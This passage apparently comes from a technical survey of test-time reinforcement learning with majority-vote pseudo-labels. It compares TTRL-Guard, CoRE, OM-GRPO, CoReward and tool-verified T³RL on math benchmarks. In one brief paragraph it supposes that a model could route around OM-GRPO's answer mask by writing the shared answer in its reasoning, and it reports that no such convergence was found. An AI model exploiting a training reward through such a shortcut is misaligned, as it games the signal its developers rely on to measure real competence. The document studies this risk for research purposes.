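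Validation also resolves many of the false alarms. If the flip rate falls and the vote share rises, a sample of labelled questions can show whether the model is settling on right answers or wrong ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* recommends watching for a training reward that has levelled off while test performance stays flat, and measuring test performance requires true answers. Validation usually detects a fall only after it has begun, but if the program has saved checkpoints, it can go back to the best one. That checkpoint's accuracy should then be measured on a separate labelled set, because the highest of many noisy scores probably overstates accuracy a little.

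In He and colleagues' run on 32 questions with wrong majorities, a validation set of unseen questions would have made the training look successful, even though the model was settling on wrong answers to its training questions. When a model trains on the questions it has to answer, some of the labelled questions should therefore come from the training set, with their true answers kept out of the reward, and each question should be tracked separately. Including true answers in the training reduced collapse in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), but a question whose answer the model has trained on no longer provides an independent check.

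## Changes meant to stop wrong majorities from spreading

A labelled validation set can show that training has begun to do harm, but it doesn't change the reward that causes the harm. Researchers have tried to change the training itself by giving some votes less weight, training on only part of each response, or using evidence from outside the vote. A method that relies only on vote counts can slow the spread of a wrong answer but can't identify it as wrong.

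Two example questions help to compare the methods. On the contested question, as in the earlier example, 45 percent of responses give one wrong answer, 35 percent give the correct answer, and the rest are spread across other answers. On the decisive question, 80 percent give one wrong answer, 10 percent give the correct answer, and the rest are again spread across other answers. Most of the methods help with the contested question, but few help with the decisive one.

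### Slowing down contested questions

TTRL-Guard, a training method that Lin and colleagues based on their study of the extinction window, tracks each question's vote share and flip rate, then intervenes in three ways.

The first change gives less weight to questions whose label keeps changing. The weight is 1 minus half the flip rate, so a question whose label changed in two of its last five votes gets a weight of 0.8. If the majority's vote share is also above 60 percent, the weight drops by another 30 percent, to 0.56. A question that has never been contested but has a high vote share gets a weight of 0.85 a limited number of times, in case it is stuck on a wrong answer. After that, it gets full weight, even if its stable majority answer is wrong.

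The paper defines this weight as a multiplier on the rewards but later uses it as a multiplier on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. As Mehrish and Vascon point out, GRPO's normalization cancels any scaling of a question's rewards, because the standard deviation scales by the same factor. Only multiplying the loss would therefore change the size of the update.

The second intervention protects runners-up. While a question's flip rate is above 0.3, any losing answer with at least 8 of the 32 rollouts earns a small reward. The program computes a separate loss from these rewards and mixes it with the ordinary one, giving it a share of up to 30 percent. On the contested question, plain voting gives each correct rollout an advantage of −0.90. If the separate loss also uses GRPO and has its full share, this becomes

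$$0.7\times(-0.90)+0.3\times 1.36\approx -0.22.$$

The update still pushes the correct answer down, but only a quarter as strongly. On the decisive question, about 3 of the 32 rollouts give the correct answer, too few for it to qualify. Wrong runners-up qualify as easily as correct ones. Lin and colleagues found that raising the share above 30 percent made the results worse.

The third intervention skips a question's update 70 percent of the time if the question was once contested and its vote share has since averaged more than 50 percent over five votes. This slows lock-in without reversing it. A majority that was wrong and stable from the start never triggers the rule.

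The table gives pass@1 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. It includes two rival methods that Lin and colleagues ran: SCOPE, which weights votes by the model's confidence in each reasoning step, and CoVerRL, which trains the model to check solutions as well as write them.

| Model | Plain voting | TTRL-Guard | SCOPE | CoVerRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 27.6% |
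| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.5% | 58.0% |

SCOPE beat TTRL-Guard on Llama, mainly because of MATH-500, where it scored 61.7 percent to TTRL-Guard's 57.3. CoVerRL beat TTRL-Guard on AMC with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B. TTRL-Guard's largest gain was on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where accuracy rose from 15.6 percent with plain voting to 24.1. That is a relative gain of 54 percent, but it amounts to two or three more correct answers out of 30, and it accounts for two thirds of the model's average gain.

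In the question-by-question results, TTRL-Guard seems to protect correct answers that the model already had, but it rarely replaces an answer that was wrong from the start. For Llama on MATH-500, the share of degraded questions fell from 53.8 to 24.0 percent, and the share answered correctly throughout rose from 2.8 to 32.0 percent. The share that was always wrong fell only slightly, from 36.4 to 35.2 percent. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, degraded questions fell from 13.8 to 3.8 percent, while always-wrong ones rose slightly, from 20.2 to 22.0 percent.

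As with plain voting, these class results don't fit the accuracy scores well. Llama's degraded questions lost an average of 63 points each with plain voting and 75 with TTRL-Guard. Across all questions, those losses lower average accuracy by about 34 points with plain voting and 18 with TTRL-Guard. Switching to TTRL-Guard should therefore raise pass@1 by about 16 points, but it rose by only 5.2.

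Training for fewer passes may help as much as using TTRL-Guard. *TTRL* reported 61.6 percent for the same Llama model on MATH-500 after 10 passes with plain majority voting. That is higher than the 57.3 percent reported for TTRL-Guard after 30 passes, although the two papers' evaluations may differ in other ways.

### Weighing the reasoning behind a vote

CoRE, from Mehrish and Vascon, uses the text of each rollout's reasoning and the model's confidence in it, as well as its answer. It links rollouts that give the same answer. A link is stronger if the two texts resemble each other, measured by the four-character strings they share, and if the model assigned high probability to the tokens in both. An iterative procedure then finds the group of rollouts with the strongest links to one another, and that group's answer becomes the pseudo-label.

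In the simplified case that Mehrish and Vascon analyse, where all the links within a group are equally strong, a correct group of $n_c$ rollouts beats a wrong group of $n_w$ when

$$(n_c-1)\,s_c\,u_c > (n_w-1)\,s_w\,u_w.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of the reasoning within a group and $u$ is the group's confidence weight. If similarity and confidence are the same in both groups, the larger group wins, as in an ordinary vote.

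Similarity alone has a limited effect. With the paper's settings, it ranges only from 0.55 to 1, because any two rollouts with the same answer count as at least somewhat similar, so the correct group's similarity can be at most 1.8 times the wrong group's. Differences in confidence can have a larger effect. At the confidence gap that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the wrong group's weight was about 0.29 times the correct group's.

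With 64 rollouts, the contested question has 29 wrong responses and 22 correct ones, so the correct group needs only 0.39 times the similarity of the wrong group and wins easily. The decisive question has 51 wrong responses and 6 correct ones, so the correct group would need $0.29\times 50/5=2.9$ times the similarity, which is impossible. If all 64 rollouts give one of two answers, CoRE can recover the right one at this confidence gap only if at least 10 rollouts are correct.

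This assumes that the model is more confident when it is right. If it is confident in a wrong answer, its confidence strengthens the wrong group. CoRE also gives less weight to questions whose winning group is loosely connected, but a decisive wrong majority with similar reasoning is tightly connected, so the question keeps nearly all its weight.

Mehrish and Vascon tested seven models on six test sets: AMC, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond, the full MATH-500, and each of the two hardest levels of MATH-500 separately. Averaged over the 42 combinations of model and test set, CoRE scored 21.7 points higher than the untrained model, and plain voting scored 20.4 points higher. CoRE did better than plain voting in 27 combinations, tied in 2 and did worse in 13. On the two hardest levels of MATH-500, it did better in 13 of 14 comparisons, by up to 6.2 points. But on the full MATH-500 set it did worse than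 plain voting with six of the seven models, usually by less than a point.

The largest loss came from Qwen3-8B on GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 37.4 percent with CoRE and 42.0 percent with plain voting. On AIME 2024, it scored 42.8 percent with CoRE and 46.7 percent with plain voting. Mehrish and Vascon attribute CoRE's failures mostly to models that can hardly solve the questions, but Qwen3-8B was one of the strongest models they tested.

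### Leaving the answer out of the update

The methods described so far change which answer wins the vote or how much the win counts. Ye and colleagues change which tokens are updated based on the vote. Their method, Outcome-Masked GRPO (OM-GRPO), still computes rewards from the final answers, but it applies the advantage only to the reasoning and formatting tokens and leaves the tokens inside the answer box out of the update.

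A simplified model of the answer token explains why this should help against a shared answer such as 1. The score for answer $k$ to question $x$ is

$$\ell_k(x)=w_k\cdot h(x)+b_k,$$

where $h(x)$ encodes the question and the reasoning, and $b_k$ is the same for every question. Ye and colleagues show that an update changes $b_k$ in proportion to the total advantage of the rollouts that ended in $k$. Each time 1 wins a vote, $b_1$ rises and 1 becomes more likely on all questions, including ones the model hasn't seen. With the answer tokens masked, the vote no longer pushes on this shared term directly.

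The mask doesn't have to be complete. When the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, training on the 7,500 MATH problems stayed stable. With half the update, accuracy gradually declined, and with three quarters it collapsed quickly.

OM-GRPO also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a soft reward, the fraction of answers that match the rollout's own, so an answer with 35 percent of the votes gets 0.35 instead of 0. The table shows how this and TTRL-Guard's protection of runners-up change the advantage of a correct rollout. The values apply when every response has a readable answer, each scattered error has 1 percent of the votes, and TTRL-Guard's extra loss has its full 30 percent share on the contested question.

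| Question | Plain voting | TTRL-Guard's runner-up reward | Soft reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested (45% wrong, 35% correct) | −0.90 | −0.22 | +0.14 |
| Decisive (80% wrong, 10% correct) | −2.00 | −2.00 | −1.84 |

On the contested question, the soft reward changes the push on the correct answer from negative to slightly positive, but the wrong answer still gets a larger push, +0.75, so it keeps its lead. On the decisive question, the soft reward hardly helps. Masking doesn't help either, because the update still strengthens the reasoning that leads to the wrong answer.

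Ye and colleagues trained three models on the MATH problems and tested them on the same nine benchmarks as before. OM-GRPO averaged 35.2 percent with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 31.2 percent with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 43.3 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. It beat plain voting by 2.6, 0.3 and 1.8 points, though the advantage on Llama is too small to mean much. It achieved 91 to 97 percent of the gain from gold rewards. Plain voting's figures come from its best checkpoint, so they reflect early stopping rather than a collapsed model.

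OM-GRPO helps most clearly when the model trains on test questions, where it preserves correct answers that the model finds only occasionally. The table averages scores across five mathematics tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500 and GSM8K. Each cell gives the score before training, after training with plain voting and after training with OM-GRPO.

| Model | Single response right | At least one response right |
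|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3 / 38.0 / 41.5% | 49.6 / 47.3 / 52.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6 / 33.2 / 34.2% | 46.3 / 37.0 / 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7 / 46.9 / 46.8% | 56.8 / 52.2 / 55.2% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods have practically the same single-response accuracy, but the model trained with OM-GRPO finds the right answer at least once on more questions. On AIME 2024, plain voting cut the number of questions that Llama answered correctly at least once from seven to two, while OM-GRPO kept it at seven. But after training with OM-GRPO, two of the three models could no longer find some correct answers that they could find before.

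A model could bypass the mask by writing the shared answer in its reasoning, just before the box. Ye and colleagues looked for convergence in the reasoning and found none. In their view, an earlier method, RESTRAIN, which tries to stabilize training through regularization, leaves the shortcut through the answer tokens hard to eliminate.

### Comparing rewordings and solutions

CoReward, one of the baselines in Ye and colleagues' experiments, takes a vote on each question and another on a reworded version, then uses each vote to label the other version. Suppose most responses to the original divisor question end in 22 and most responses to the rewording end in 24. Rollouts on the original now earn the reward for answering 24, so even a decisive wrong majority no longer reinforces itself there. But rollouts on the reworded question earn the reward for answering 22. CoReward doesn't identify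 the right answer, and if both versions produce the same wrong majority, it still rewards that answer on both.

CoReward averaged 34.7 percent over the nine benchmarks with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, about two points above plain voting, but it scored slightly below plain voting with the other two models. It also failed in the 10-pass runs.

OM-GRPO instead shows the model two of its own solutions to a question and has it write only a final answer. Eight rollouts give 56 ordered pairs, so the pool grows from 8 answers to 64 without any new long solutions. The soft reward then uses the answer frequencies in this larger pool. If the model can recognize the better of two solutions, a correct answer gains votes that it would not get from more sampling. On the questions that matter most here, where few solutions are correct, most pairs contain two wrong solutions, so the correct answer seldom appears in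 a comparison.

This extra step made the winning answer more accurate with all three models, most clearly early and midway through training. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, OM-GRPO with comparisons averaged 35.2 percent, while a version with 64 full rollouts and no comparisons averaged 34.4 and took 3.6 times as long to train. The gap is small for runs this noisy. But the larger batch didn't help, as one would expect if most of the remaining errors came from bias in the model, which extra rollouts can't remove.

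### Checking answers with code

Running a program can provide information that the votes and the model's confidence don't. Liao and colleagues use this information in T³RL (Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning).

1. The model answers a question 64 times, as in ordinary test-time training.
2. For each rollout, a second language model, the verifier, reads the question and the solution and writes a short Python program to compute the answer. Its instructions tell it to work from the question and not to assume that the solution is correct.
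3. An interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the rollout's answer, the rollout counts as verified.
4. Each verified rollout gets $\omega$ votes and every other rollout gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the update proceeds as usual.

In the main experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, $\omega=5$ worked best. Suppose the verifier approves half of the correct rollouts and a fifth of the wrong ones. A correct rollout then averages $1+4\times 0.5=3$ votes, and a wrong one averages $1+4\times 0.2=1.8$. For every 100 rollouts, the correct answer wins by 105 votes to 81 on the contested question but loses by 30 to 144 on the decisive one. Even with a perfect verifier, it would lose the decisive question by 50 to 80. With $\omega=10$, which did about as well in the experiments, a perfect verifier would give it 100 votes, which would correct the label.

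Tool verification can therefore overturn a decisive wrong majority, but only with an accurate verifier, a large weight and some correct rollouts. The program's output doesn't count as an answer itself, so if no rollout ends in 24, a verifier that computes 24 leaves all of them unverified and the usual wrong answer wins. Discarding every unverified rollout would let a single correct one win, but a single mistaken approval could also decide the label. Liao and colleagues found discarding them less reliable than using a moderate weight.

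The verifier can also make the same mistake as the solution. A program that counts the divisors of 360 by trying every number from 2 to 359 prints 22, which confirms the wrong answer. This is more likely when the verifier takes its approach from the solution it is checking. A verifier with only half a billion parameters often skipped the calculation and printed the answer it had been given. When it checked answers for a model of the same size, average accuracy was 14.3 percent, down from 15.7 percent with plain voting.

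With a verifier of 1.5 billion parameters, T³RL beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% → 20.8% | 48.9% → 50.9% | 73.0% → 74.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5% → 4.1% | 28.6% → 30.7% | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 74.2% | 88.4% → 89.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5% → 8.3% | 16.9% → 19.9% | 40.0% → 42.2% |
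| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3% → 17.1% | 31.3% → 34.2% | 61.6% → 63.3% |

The first figure in each pair is for plain voting and the second is for T³RL. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs, and Liao and colleagues took some of the plain-voting figures from *TTRL* instead of running both methods side by side. But T³RL scored higher in all 15 comparisons, which would be unlikely if verification did nothing.

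Other experiments test parts of the method separately. On AIME 2024, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that judged solutions without running code raised accuracy from 15.8 to 18.3 percent, and adding code execution raised it to 20.8 percent. When the model being trained verified its own solutions with code execution, accuracy was 16.7 percent. The other two models lost much less by checking themselves. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 39.8 percent as its own verifier and 40.0 percent with the external one. Letting the trained model run code while solving the problems gave worse results than plain voting. Liao and colleagues attribute this to coding errors mixing with reasoning errors in the vote.

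Verification corrected fewer labels than these gains might suggest. It changed the winning answer on 5.4 percent of AIME 2024 questions, 10.8 percent of AMC questions and 12.9 percent of MATH-500 questions. Before training, what appears to be the same model had wrong majorities on 80.8, 50.6 and 35.0 percent of these questions, respectively. Even if every change had replaced a wrong answer with the right one, verification would have corrected only about 7 percent of the wrong majorities on AIME, 21 percent on AMC and 37 percent on MATH-500.

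The actual figures were probably lower. Without any training, verification raised the accuracy of a 16-response vote by 1.6 points on AIME, 2.1 on AMC and 0.5 on MATH-500. Some of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a right answer with a wrong one. The gain on AIME was larger after training, which may be partly because better labels early in the run led to better votes later.

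A more reliable check makes a much larger difference. Liao and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about two people who each either always lie or always tell the truth. The verifier translated each puzzle into logical constraints and checked them with Z3, a program that finds assignments satisfying such constraints. Accuracy started at 52.1 percent, fell to 48.6 with plain voting and rose to 78.5 with verification. The constraints capture the whole puzzle, while a Python program may capture only part of a competition question.

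Liao and colleagues suggest theorem checkers, simulators and document retrieval as extensions. A theorem checker can guarantee that a proof follows from its premises, but not that someone translated the original question correctly. Essays and open-ended judgements may have no executable check. Replacing the tool with another trained model is risky. Ye and colleagues report that training without answer keys also collapsed quickly when the rewards came from process reward models, which are networks trained to score the steps of a solution.

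### Easier questions and shorter runs

Changing the training questions or stopping early doesn't change the reward. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO without the collapse they saw on the full set. Easier questions have fewer wrong majorities, and their leading answers get larger vote shares, which makes it harder for an answer shared across questions, such as 1, to take over.

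This approach avoids wrong majorities instead of correcting them. It also requires some way to tell which questions are easy. Correct answers would identify the easy questions, but anyone who had those answers could simply reward the model for matching them. Vote share can be measured without correct answers, but selecting questions with a high vote share would keep those where a large majority is wrong and discard those where a narrow majority is right. And if the model has to answer the training questions themselves, leaving out the hard ones doesn't help it answer them.

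Early stopping needs true answers only for a validation set. In the full DAPO run, an answer key for one of the three tests would have been enough to choose a good checkpoint for all of them, because their scores peaked at nearly the same time. Early stopping preserves the gains made before a collapse, but also any wrong majorities that had already locked in. Adding some questions with true answers to the training set, as in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, goes further, because the reward on those questions no longer depends on the vote.

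### How the gains compare

Most of these methods have been tested with different models, questions and training lengths, but a few combinations overlap. The table shows each method's gain, in percentage points, over the plain-voting result in its own paper.

| Model and test | TTRL-Guard | CoRE | T³RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | +6.2 | – | +3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | +5.5 | – | +2.9 |
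| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | +5.2 | – | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | +1.1 | – | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AMC | +2.2 | – | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +1.9 | – | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | – | −1.1 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | – | +1.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | – | +5.3 | +1.6 |

No method is consistently best, and one AIME question is worth 3.3 points. The baselines also differ between papers. For Llama on MATH-500, plain voting scored 52.1 percent in Lin and colleagues' paper and 61.6 percent in Liao and colleagues'. That 9.5-point difference is larger than any gain in the table, so TTRL-Guard's larger gain is weak evidence about which method would do better in the same run.

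None of these comparisons shows whether the methods prevent a collapse, because plain voting finished at or above its starting accuracy in almost all of them. The best evidence on collapse comes from Ye and colleagues' 10-pass run of about 590 steps, in which plain voting fell to near-zero accuracy while OM-GRPO stayed close to the run with gold rewards. The run on easier DAPO questions also continued well past the point where accuracy on the full set had fallen, but it used different questions.

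In theory, tool verification should also make a collapse harder. Suppose a third of the responses answer 1 regardless of the question. In a plain vote, 1 wins whenever the most common answer among the other responses makes up less than 50 percent of them. If that answer is correct and verification triples its votes, while the 1s stay unverified, 1 wins only when that share is below about 17 percent. Liao and colleagues trained for 10 passes on MATH-500, 30 on AMC and 80 on AIME, but plain voting didn't collapse in those runs, so this protection remains untested.
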